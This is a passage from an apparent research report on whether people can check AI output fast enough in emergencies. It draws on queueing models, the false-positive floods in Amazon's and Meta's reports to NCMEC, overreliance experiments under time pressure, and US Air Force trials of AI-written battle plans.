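Here t is the average time a check takes. The middle term depends on v, which measures how much checking times vary. It is their variance divided by t², so it is 0 if every check takes the same time. The first term, which measures congestion, is 1 when the checker is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%.

Suppose one checker takes six minutes per item on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, so v equals 1. Most checks then take less than six minutes, but about one in twenty takes more than 18 minutes.

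| Items per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 6 min | 0.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 24 min | 3.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 54 min | 8.1 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 min | 18 |
| 12 | 120% | No limit | Two more every hour |

When volume rises from 5 items an hour to 9.5, the checker's work nearly doubles, but each item waits 19 times as long. At 5 an hour, the checker has 30 spare minutes in every hour to catch up after a run of slow items. At 9.5, the checker has only three, so one slow half-hour can delay everything for the rest of the day.

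When a checker is busy almost all the time, a small change in checking time has a large effect on how long items wait. If 9.5 items arrive an hour, a tool that cut the average check from 6 minutes to 5.4 would reduce the average wait from 114 minutes to 32. If each check took 12 seconds longer, the wait would rise to five and a half hours. Adding a second checker would reduce it to less than three minutes. A service that measures only how long its staff spend on each item would miss almost all of these changes in waiting time.

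Variation in checking time matters as much as the average. If 99 of every 100 items take 3 minutes to check and the other takes about 5 hours, perhaps because someone has to visit the site, the average is still 6 minutes. At 5 items an hour, the checker is still idle half the time, but the average wait is 77 minutes instead of 6, because items that arrive during the 5-hour check have to wait until it ends. The formula assumes that the checker finishes one item before starting the next, whereas in practice a supervisor would put the long case aside.

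The formula also assumes that the flow has gone on long enough for the queue to reach its long-run level, which takes many days. A checker who starts the morning with no backlog and receives 9.5 items an hour won't see an average wait of 114 minutes that day. Emergencies are more often short surges, and simple backlog growth describes those better. If 30 items arrive in the first hour of a flood, the checker finishes ten and has 20 left. An item that arrives at the end of that hour waits about two hours. If the flow then drops to 5 an hour, the backlog shrinks by five items an hour and takes another four hours to clear.

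For work that regularly comes in bursts, Bartolucci and Vivo replace the 1 in the middle term with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 4, the average wait at 8 items an hour rises from 24 minutes to about 60.

### Errors that come back

Some errors that escape the check return to the same team as complaints, corrections or repairs. Bartolucci and Vivo count this rework as part of the time an AI-assisted task takes. In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing the draft, and 15% of the time an error escapes and adds an average of 140 minutes. The task then takes 51 minutes on average, nine fewer than by hand, but its times vary far more, with v at 1.25 compared with 0.10 for manual work.

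With these figures, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes under manual handling and 42 minutes with AI if one task arrives every two hours. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, the average wait is almost five hours under manual handling and just over three with AI. The waits are equal when manual work would keep the team busy about 76% of the time. Below that level, the extra variation outweighs the time saved, so the queue is longer with AI even though the average task takes less time.

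The general condition for AI to shorten the wait uses the same quantities. The spread of AI times relative to manual times, (1 + v for AI)/(1 + v for manual work), must be smaller than

(manual time/AI time)² × (spare capacity with AI/spare capacity without AI)

where spare capacity is 1 − ρ. In the example the left side is about 2.05. The right side is 1.59 at one task every two hours, so AI lengthens the wait, and 3.25 at nine tasks every ten hours, so AI shortens it. A team with plenty of slack gains little from a nine-minute saving, whereas a team near its limit gains a lot.

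The overall delay is smaller than it may sound, because the formula covers only the wait before work starts, and the work itself is nine minutes shorter with AI. At one task every two hours, the time from arrival to completion, including any rework, averages 93 minutes on either route. The numbers are illustrative, since Bartolucci and Vivo did not measure a real team. They point out that the variation in AI-assisted times would be the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on rare failures that may be discovered long after the original task.

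### A busy checker checks less

A minute spent checking one output delays every other output in the queue, so each minute of checking does more harm as the queue grows. In the section on when to check, the harm from delay was a given number, but Bartolucci and Vivo derive it from the queue. In their model, a checker glances at each draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and examines it only if that likelihood is above a threshold. Like the threshold error rate in the previous section, this threshold rises when each minute of checking does more harm, as happens when the queue lengthens.

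The paper compares two settings with the same team and number of tasks, but risky drafts are more common in the second. The checker stops once a draft's remaining chance of error falls to a threshold, which rises from 10.6% in the first setting to 32.9% in the second. By the paper's formula, a draft that looks as likely to be wrong as right would get 46 minutes of checking in the first setting and 13 in the second. It would then go out with an 11% chance of still being wrong in the first setting and a 33% chance in the second.

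The average time per task, including rework, also rises from 40 minutes to 50, and the average wait rises from 45 minutes to 106, even though no extra tasks have arrived. Floods and attacks often bring both more reports and more confusing ones, and each of these would raise the threshold.

The model predicts what a rational person who is neither careless nor tired would do. Experiments are needed to test whether real people under pressure choose the right things to skip. The model sometimes has more than one solution for the same workload, one with short queues and careful checking and others with long queues and little checking. Bartolucci and Vivo report the least congested solution.

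### When AI relieves an overloaded team

If a team receives more work than it can do by hand, its backlog grows without limit, and AI can stop this if two conditions hold. The first concerns the time each task takes:

review time + (chance that an error escapes × average rework) < time to do the task by hand

The main example meets this condition, with 51 minutes against 60. How fast the tool writes its draft doesn't appear in it at all.

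The second condition is that the team uses AI for enough of its tasks. If 1.1 tasks arrive every hour, the team has 66 minutes of manual work for every 60 minutes available. Each task done with AI saves nine minutes, so the team has to use it for at least 61% of tasks to keep up. At 1.2 tasks an hour, even using AI for every task would leave 61.2 minutes of work for each hour, and the backlog would keep growing.

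This can relieve some overloaded teams, and the saving it requires is modest. But the test must count all the rework. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look cheaper than it is if customers, auditors or another department have to deal with the errors. The test also assumes that the tasks would have existed without AI. If nobody would have raised an alert without the tool, checking it replaces no manual work and only adds to the load. Whether that extra work is worth doing depends on how many of the alerts are real.

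### Rare cases among many flags

Suppose an emergency service uses an AI tool to search 10,000 messages for the 20 sent by people who are trapped. The base rate, or the share of messages that are real cases, is 0.2%. The tool finds 19 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 2% of the other messages, producing about 200 false positives. A person then has about 219 flags to check. At three minutes each, this takes about 11 hours, or 35 minutes for every real case found.

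The service then adds 100,000 social media posts, which contain another 20 real cases. The tool is as accurate as before. It finds 19 of the new cases and wrongly flags about 2,000 harmless posts. The service has now found twice as many trapped people, but the checkers have ten times as many flags to check. This takes them 112 hours, or about three hours for each real case found.

When real cases are rare, halving the base rate roughly doubles the number of false positives for each case found. People usually search the most promising material first, so each time they extend the search, the base rate tends to fall. The tool's accuracy doesn't show this, because the share of flags that are real depends just as much on what the tool searches.

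### Amazon's million reports

An extreme example comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, which passes the reports on to police through its CyberTipline. In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports from scanning images and videos that it was collecting from the public web to train AI models. People at the company later reviewed the reports, verified 4,376 and withdrew the other 99.60% as false positives.

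Scanning software, not generative AI, produced these flags. It compared each file's digital fingerprint with a database of known abuse material, a method called hashing. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report, an Amazon spokesperson said the company had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. With such a threshold, the software accepts looser matches, so more of its flags are wrong.

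Yet the software must have wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand harmless files, because Amazon scanned billions. Real cases were so much rarer that there were still 250 false positives for every verified file. If a reviewer needed ten seconds per flagged file, checking them all would take about 3,050 hours, or 42 minutes for each verified file.

The false-positive figure is Amazon's own, because NCMEC could not have done that review itself. Its staff told the researcher Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, that the reports contained neither the files nor their fingerprints. The reports also gave no location or suspect, and according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, none of them gave police anything to act on. Amazon had the files and could check them in seconds, while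 NCMEC and the police could not check them at all, however many people they hired.

People also misread the total. NCMEC's reporting form has a single box marked "Generative AI", and companies tick it for many reasons. Pfefferkorn describes how, in July 2025, the New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. A press release for a Senate bill repeated the idea. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that Amazon's reports concerned suspected matches to existing files, and the story became that training data contained hundreds of thousands of real abuse images. The number fell to 4,376 only after Amazon's review. At each stage, readers mistook a count of unconfirmed reports for a count of findings, and for about six months lawmakers and journalists had a false idea of how much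 AI-generated material companies were reporting.

Amazon chose the threshold and avoided the risk of missing an illegal file, but NCMEC received the reports and had to deal with the false positives. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of gap between workers and employers. Amazon (2026) later told Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that it had added filters that substantially reduce false positives. By August 2026, according to the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, people at Amazon were reviewing matches from the public web before reporting them, and the reports included the source address and the file.

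### Meta's tips and the investigators

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sends NCMEC far more reports than any other company, including nearly 11 million of the 21.3 million reports in 2025. A large share of Meta's reports that year concerned real abuse images, and the dispute is about the rest. In February 2026, investigators testified that Meta's automated moderation was sending them tips they could not use. In March, NCMEC told the Senate committee that it had found "consistency and quality issues" in nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about the online enticement and trafficking of children, and that police could not pursue many of them. It also complained of duplicates, violent content unrelated to children, and false positives from software that looks for minors posing as adults.

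The Washington Times (2026) reported that police had closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they contained too little information for them to open an investigation. It's unclear whether those percentages cover all of Meta's reports or only the 1.2 million.

Urgente24's *La IA multiplicó el abuso sexual infantil online*, an Argentine account of another Bloomberg investigation, describes how police are affected now that most technology companies have replaced human moderators with AI systems that flag content automatically. Kevin Roughton, who commands North Carolina's task force, said the team spends much of its time on cases that any human reviewer would immediately recognise as not criminal. He gave the example of teenagers trading crude insults during a video game, which such a system reports as a sexual approach to a child.

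Tips to the North Carolina team almost doubled in a year, to more than 52,000. If a first look at each took ten minutes, those first looks would occupy nearly five people full time. In Minnesota, the agent in charge said the team had had the same resources for ten years. A team that was busy 60% of the time would need 120% of its available time if tips doubled and it got no extra staff, so its backlog would keep growing.

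Some checks also take longer than they used to. Investigators may need hours to decide whether an image shows a real child or one invented by an AI model, and local police sometimes spend weeks on a case before they find out. These long checks increase both the average and the variation of checking times in the queueing formula, so they delay other cases by more than their own length would suggest.

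Meta (2026) disputed NCMEC's account in a letter to Grassley. It argued that part of the surge came from the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that requires companies to report enticement and trafficking as well as abuse images. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* supports this, linking the law to increases of 158% in enticement reports and 323% in trafficking reports in a year. Meta also said that it had fixed the duplicates and the violent content. Its age-detection software had been in use for years, but police had told the company that the reports didn't explain why Meta believed a user was a minor, so judges would not authorise requests for records. Meta therefore added an explanation, the user's profile text and at least 30 messages of conversation to text-based reports.

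In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a category for less serious sexual conversations so that NCMEC could make those reports available for information without sending them to the task forces. Meta says it discovered in January 2026 that an error in NCMEC's code was sending them to the task forces anyway. Correcting the error cut the number of reports without abuse images that reached investigators by about 45%.

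If Meta is right, a large part of the investigators' load came from neither the AI system nor the new law, and a small fix removed it without making any detector more accurate. This doesn't resolve Roughton's complaint about teenagers' insults, since a person still has to read any such report that arrives. But the number of tips an investigator receives would be a poor measure of how often the AI was wrong. In August 2026, NCMEC wrote to Grassley that Meta, Amazon and the other six companies he had questioned had all significantly improved their reports.

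Even a perfectly accurate system would leave investigators to sort urgent reports from the rest. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports in 2025 as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, which is about one in 400. Many of the other reports also concerned real abuse, so an investigator looking for a child who needs help tonight is searching for something much rarer than a genuine report.

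### Will human checking become the scarce resource?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a broader argument from the same imbalance. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) The paper compares the cost of having AI do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. The first cost falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the second depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. As the gap widens, AI can cheaply do more and more tasks whose results are too expensive to check. People's capacity to verify results then limits the economy, and extra output adds value only to the extent that people can verify it.

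Catalini and colleagues suggest that chat, images and short pieces of code were the first AI products to succeed because a person can judge the results in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks take more time to check, but competition still pushes companies to use AI for them. A company that skips the check keeps the savings, while much of the harm from errors falls on others.

They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by spending years on routine tasks, which AI is taking over. Meanwhile, experienced staff are turning their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. An emergency service would then have fewer duty officers who have written enough situation reports themselves to notice what is missing from one.

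This is a theoretical model, and its central prediction depends on how quickly the need for checking falls as the tools improve. In the earlier example with ten-hour errors, cutting a tool's error rate from 10% to 1% reduced the best checking time per output from 12.3 minutes to 0.8. The same staff could then handle about 15 times as many outputs, so checking time would become scarcer only if the volume grew by more than that. But checkers would still miss as many errors per hundred outputs as before, so a service that kept up with 15 times the volume would also let 15 times as many errors through to decisions.

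Using AI to check AI output could lower the cost of checking too, but Catalini and colleagues argue that it creates "false confidence" because the two systems tend to have the same blind spots. The size of this problem depends on how much the blind spots overlap. If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, only 4% get past both when their misses are unrelated. When they miss exactly the same errors, 20% still get through, and the second check adds only reassurance. The overlap will vary with the systems and the task, so a general economic model can't determine it.

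NCMEC's own work shows that software can do much of the checking once people have made the difficult judgement. Its analysts look at an image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list they share with companies. Software can then recognise further copies without anyone looking again. Of the 55.7 million images and videos that companies sent NCMEC in 2025, only 21.2 million were unique, so more than 60% were repeats. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Amazon used the same kind of matching in its scan but lost much of this advantage by accepting looser matches.

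## What do people do with AI output when time is short?

An official who has too little time to check AI output properly can accept it after a lighter check, decide without it, or check it properly anyway and decide late. Checking less can be the rational choice when work is piling up, but that conclusion comes from theoretical models, which can't show how real people behave.

The main worry is overreliance, which means accepting AI output that the person should have rejected or checked further. Researchers can measure it only if they know when the AI advice was wrong, which is hard to establish during a real emergency. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments on other kinds of work.

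### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. More than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. They estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells, a figure laboratories need before they run certain genetic tests. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images and no time limit for the rest. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

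The researchers measured how far each person moved from their own estimate towards the AI system's:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40% and the AI estimate is 60%. Reliance is 0 if the pathologist's final answer is 40%, 0.5 if it is 50%, and 1 if it is 60%.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. If time pressure had no effect, fewer than 2% of such experiments would show a difference at least this large (t(27) = 2.55, p = 0.017). But the shift is small, and in the example it would move the final answer from 49.6% to 50.8%.

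Moving about halfway toward advice is not obviously a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a rational person would give good, independent advice about as much weight as their own estimate, although people usually move only about 30% of the way. Reliance becomes overreliance when the advice is bad, but the average shift doesn't separate good advice from bad.

The formula also ignores whether people move toward the advice or away from it. A pathologist who said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and then answered 30% would still score 0.25. A second analysis that accounts for direction found that under time pressure, the weight people gave to the AI estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Even this may exaggerate the change. Hurried first estimates were less accurate, and if they were also more erratic, they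 would predict a person's later answer less well, regardless of how that person treated the advice.

To see whether the advice did harm, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. They counted how often someone whose first estimate was on the correct side of that threshold followed wrong advice to the other side. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. In those cases, the final answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, chance could explain the difference.

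People were still more accurate overall with the AI system. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 points without a time limit and 15.3 with the countdown. With AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2, so hurried people with AI did better than unhurried people without it. Some of that gain may come from practice, because everyone used the AI system in the second round. At the 25% line, though, people followed the advice to a wrong answer 38 times and to a right one 29 times.

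More experienced staff relied less on the AI's advice. People who felt more confident while using the AI system relied on it more, and people were generally more confident with AI than without it. A checker's confidence may therefore be a poor sign that the check was thorough.

### Ten minutes to read seven documents

Estimating cell percentages takes a single look, but officials often have to form a judgment from many conflicting documents. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave such a task to 393 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants played city council members deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the water supply. The company would address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Each participant had to write an essay justifying their decision, using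 seven documents that included a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a government brochure on the chemical and a largely irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

The researchers randomly gave people 10 or 30 minutes. They also varied when people could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and loaded with all seven documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about which sources to trust, and lost points for invented claims, repetition and writing errors.

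| When the chatbot was available | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored about twice as high as those who got it only at the end. With thirty minutes, those who got it at the end scored higher. The effect of the chatbot's timing clearly depended on how long people had (p < 0.001). However, the ten-minute advantage of early access over no chatbot (3.80 against 2.75) was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences among the four groups with thirty minutes.

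The benefit of extra time is clearer. Another twenty minutes raised the average score by 3.0 points for people who never had the chatbot, but by only 0.7 for those who had it at the beginning. Many people with early access used it to summarise or clarify the documents, and Zhi and colleagues suggest that the summaries led them to settle on a view of the problem too soon.

People with ten minutes who got the chatbot at the end had it for just over three minutes, and 38% of them said they had made little or no use of it. This is the clearest example in these experiments of people ignoring a tool because they were in a hurry. Ignoring it was probably sensible, because they were already part-way through an essay and learning what the chatbot could offer would have taken time they needed for writing.

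The experiment did not test whether people catch AI errors. The researchers found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document in their own trials, so there may have been few errors to catch. But participants would have had little chance of spotting a false statement about most of the documents without opening them again, because after ten minutes every group could recall the main ideas of only about two of the seven.

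Extra time did not necessarily lead to more checking either. People who had the chatbot throughout recalled 1.9 documents after ten minutes and 2.0 after thirty, while those without it recalled 2.1 and 3.0. With thirty minutes, the chatbot group also opened fewer documents while writing than the group without it (2.4 vs. 3.6) and was less often right about which sources to trust (34% vs. 44%). An official who starts with the AI summary and plans to read the sources later may not read them even if the deadline is extended.

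### Does the advice come before or after the person's own answer?

Earlier experiments had found that it matters whether people see AI advice before or after giving their own answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave online workers logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. The AI adviser recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the advice with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers defined overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a participant gave as the final answer.

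In one experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without on-screen timers. When the advice came with the puzzle, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). However, people who had worked against the timers kept hurrying after the timers disappeared, which made the blocks harder to compare. In a follow-up experiment, each of 316 people worked either with or without timers for the full twenty minutes.

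| | Accuracy, untimed | Accuracy, timed | Seconds per puzzle, untimed | Seconds per puzzle, timed | Overreliance, untimed | Overreliance, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice with the puzzle | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Advice after own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

When the advice came with the puzzle, people under time pressure followed bad advice nearly three times in five, compared with two in five for the untimed group (p = 0.008). The increase was smaller and less certain among people who had to answer before seeing the advice. Answering first added 14 seconds per puzzle.

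Accuracy fell by only three points under time pressure, despite the increase in overreliance. Someone who copied every recommendation without reading the puzzle would have scored 70%, because second-best answers earned half marks. People working alone against the clock scored 51%. Relying on the AI adviser was therefore a good response to the timer, even though it let more errors through. Time pressure reduced what people added to the advice, from seven points above simple copying to four.

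People who often followed bad AI advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. In an exploratory analysis, this overreliant group scored 55% on hard, timed puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others gained little from answering first.

Time pressure can also make people rely on AI less. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues, who found that giving people less time to reconsider an answer after the AI advice arrived usually made them stick to their own. Many of Zhi's participants also ignored the chatbot they were given late. Together, these findings suggest that people under a deadline tend to keep whichever answer they have first. If so, control room staff are likely to rely too much on AI recommendations shown at the start of every case and to ignore recommendations added at the last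 minute, even correct ones.

### Hurry and fear of mistakes

Officials in a crisis are short of time and afraid of getting things wrong, and these two pressures can have different effects. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people are barely better than chance. The workers gave an answer, saw the AI verdict and gave a final answer. The researchers chose the reviews so the AI verdict was right half the time.

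Everyone worked under three sets of rules. In one, each correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In another, each incorrect answer also cost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds. Some workers also saw an explanation of the AI's verdict, either highlighted words in the review or a short text written by ChatGPT.

Among workers who saw an explanation, the time limit made them worse both at switching to the AI verdict when it was right and at keeping their own answer when it was wrong. They became less able to tell good advice from bad, which is a broader problem than trusting the AI too much. The effect was strongest with ChatGPT's explanations (p < 0.01 for both effects), which sounded reasonable but could have supported either verdict. One worker admitted that they "just went with" the AI decision in the timed cases.

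The workers also hurried more than they needed to, taking an average of 20 seconds per review when they were allowed 30.

The threat of losing money slowed the workers down instead, like the official who checks anyway and decides late. They spent 40% longer on their initial answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason is that they had only the text of the review, and reading it for longer could not reveal who had written it. Similarly, a duty officer who rereads an AI summary several times without opening the logs has nothing to check it against.

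### Teams working to a deadline

Two small field studies from 2026 show what people do when they can choose their own tools and methods. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams in a 28-hour hackathon, an event where teams build software to a deadline. None of the teams had rules for using AI, but all four people said they wanted to check or rework its output before using it.

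Their ability to check AI output varied. A computer science student normally gave an AI tool small pieces of work so they could review each result. At the hackathon, the student let it write larger chunks and later worried about being unable to explain every part. A software engineer working on an unfamiliar data science problem often couldn't tell whether the output was right because they didn't know the necessary mathematics, and a later deadline would not have solved that. Two others described more checking. One said their team always edited AI output after repeated hallucinations, and the other said their team went through generated code line by line and compared answers from two models.

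These four accounts show that someone can intend to check, know how to do it and still give up checking when the deadline approaches. They can't show how common each response is, because they are four people's descriptions of their own behaviour.

Sankaran and Banerjee (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI*, watched three teams of four AI researchers try to produce a research paper in 100 minutes. Observers recorded 33 uses of AI tools. The teams accepted one output as it was and modified five, but the observers recorded no decision for the other 27. The teams may still have checked those 27, since someone may have judged them privately or a busy observer may have missed the decision.

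The teams' own comments are stronger evidence. In a survey during the session, one team reported having "no time to consume AI generated results" and make informed decisions about them. Two teams said they had gone ahead when they should have been vetting the work. Sharing the output caused further delay. One team's AI-written summary of its hypotheses used unexplained acronyms, so members who had not seen the original conversation struggled to understand it. In Lijo's terms, the search time κ was longer for them than for the colleague who had written the prompts.

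One team, by contrast, decided about half an hour into the session not to use AI to design its experiment. Sankaran and Banerjee note that this was the one stage at which the team could not have recovered from a wrong output. The decision makes sense if checking an AI design properly would take about as long as producing one by hand.

The sprint had no comparison group that worked without AI or had more time, and nobody scored the teams' papers. It therefore can't show whether the AI tools caused the trouble or whether 100 minutes was too short to do research. Inexperience with the tools is an unlikely explanation, because the participants already knew them well.

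### Security officials facing an AI threat

Some evidence suggests that AI can instead make security professionals hesitate. Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, ran a simulated crisis with national security decision-makers and varied AI's role. When AI tools seemed to be shaping the main events, participants worried about overstepping and became less willing to act assertively. They did not show this reluctance when there was no AI in the scenario, or when AI gave human analysts only limited help. The size of the effect depended on participants' training.

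The Wilder School at Virginia Commonwealth University, where Whyte works, reports almost 700 participants from the United States and Europe. It also says that a small group who believed AI could eventually replace their whole profession were an exception, and reacted to the AI threat by recklessly pressing ahead.

The hesitant participants had to respond to events that an AI system was driving, and they struggled to judge what it could do and how far they should go. Checking a document against its sources would not have answered those questions, so their position was very different from that of an official with an AI summary to check.

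Whyte later ran a pair of simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the Wilder School, the crisis had three versions, one without AI, one with AI as a support tool and one in which an AI system had authority to make decisions itself. Participants behaved much as people ordinarily do in a crisis when the AI system was a tactical aid, but they hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when it was in charge.

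The support tool is the version closest to this report's subject, and it produced little unusual hesitation. Whyte's results therefore don't contradict the experiments on overreliance, and they give no reason to expect officials' natural caution to protect them from it. The hesitation is more relevant to a service whose AI agents can act without approval. Its staff might discover during an emergency that an agent has already acted, and lose time working out what it did and whether they are allowed to reverse it.

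### Would officials behave the same way?

Hurried people give more weight to advice they see at the start, and this is the finding most likely to apply in an emergency. It appears among online workers solving puzzles and, more weakly, among experienced pathologists doing a familiar task. The size of the effect in an emergency is much less certain, because some differences from these experiments would strengthen it and others would weaken it.

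Checking was unusually easy in the experiments because participants only had to look again at the puzzle, the tissue image or the seven documents, which were on the same screen as the advice. An official may have to phone a pumping station and wait for an answer. If people skip checks that take seconds, they will probably skip more of the checks that take ten minutes.

Errors were also unusually common. The AI adviser in the puzzles gave wrong or second-best answers 40% of the time, and the one judging hotel reviews was wrong half the time. People who use a more accurate tool every day will see far fewer mistakes, but they may catch a smaller share of them, as in Lijo's model.

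The time limits also differed from real deadlines. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines depend on the number of samples waiting, whereas the experiment allowed ten seconds for every image. A person with a backlog can skim the minor items and spend more time on the important ones, but none of these experiments tested how well people choose which items to skim. Nor did any of them combine a strict time limit with a penalty for mistakes, although officials in a crisis usually face both. Haduong and Smith found that the time limit made people faster and the penalty made them slower, so the combined effect is hard to predict.

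Experience should help officials in familiar situations, since the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI system in a routine part of their job. But a duty officer who has handled dozens of winter floods may never have handled a dam failure. In a dam failure, the officer would be more like the software engineer at the hackathon, who wanted to check the output but didn't know enough to judge it.

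## Do AI-written plans save time once someone has checked them?

The US Air Force has run some of the few trials in which people and AI tools planned for the same kind of urgent problem. It held three in Las Vegas in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies and Air Force programmers built the tools on site, and military staff worked through simulated combat with and without them. The tools proposed courses of action, which are worked-out plans for a commander to choose from.

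### Ten plans in eight seconds

In the DASH-2 trial in July 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon for each target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, told reporters that September that staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). But not all ten were viable, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of a plan that uses a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. The weapon exists, the aircraft can carry it and the target is real, so a planner would have to know both the sensor's limits and the forecast to spot the problem.

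In the Air Force's own, more favourable account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true, because staff make unworkable plans too. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that one fix to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90% (*AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). Neither account gives the staff's error rate.

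Published speed-ups range from 16 times, Ohlund's figure, to 400 times, which Breaking Defense calculated from the number of plans produced per minute. These figures measure how quickly options appeared, and none was published with a time for checking those options.

A rough, illustrative calculation using Claude's figures shows how much the missing checking time matters. If the staff's plans needed no check and someone had to check all ten AI plans, the AI tool would save time only if each check took less than about 1.6 minutes. If the staff's three plans needed the same check, the limit would rise to about 2.3 minutes. Either limit allows enough time to look up a forecast, but probably not to work out whether an aircraft has the fuel to reach the target and return.

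### Three hundred options per problem

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A planner who spent one minute reading each solution would need about five hours to read one tool's solutions to a single problem and about 100 hours to read its solutions to all of them.

The Air Force wanted this many plans. When it first planned a trial of tools that write whole battle plans, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024) asked companies for software that could produce "a web of all possible courses of action". In its *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to DASH-3, the laboratory acknowledged that there would be more plans than people could analyse by hand. It suggested showing them in a hypergraph,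 a diagram in which one link can join many items.

Ohlund argues for generating many plans because a commander can carry out a few and keep the rest as options while the situation develops. Unread plans take up nobody's time, and a spare could be valuable if a tanker aircraft breaks down. But a spare that nobody has checked may not work, and the planner will have to check it at the moment the first plan fails.

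The tools also ranked their options, so planners could start at the top. Some gave reasons for the ranking, and battle managers told DefenseScoop that these reasons made them more confident. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes a future in which the computer sorts and prioritises the options and a person makes only the final decisions. That would remove most of the reading, but the planner would depend on the ranking as well as the plans. Software that doesn't account for cloud cover when writing plans probably won't when ranking them, so many of the highest-ranked plans may still use infrared weapons.

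The 70% figure suggests that this is a real risk. If one fix would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, one fault caused about two-thirds or more of that company's errors. Suppose a tool offers ten plans and each has a 30% chance of being unsound. All ten will be unsound about six times in a million if their flaws are unrelated, but three times in ten if one fault always spoils them all together. A planner who spent two minutes checking each of those ten would have used 20 minutes and found no sound plan, when staff could have written three plans of their own in 16 minutes. But a planner who recognises the fault can reject every affected plan at once.

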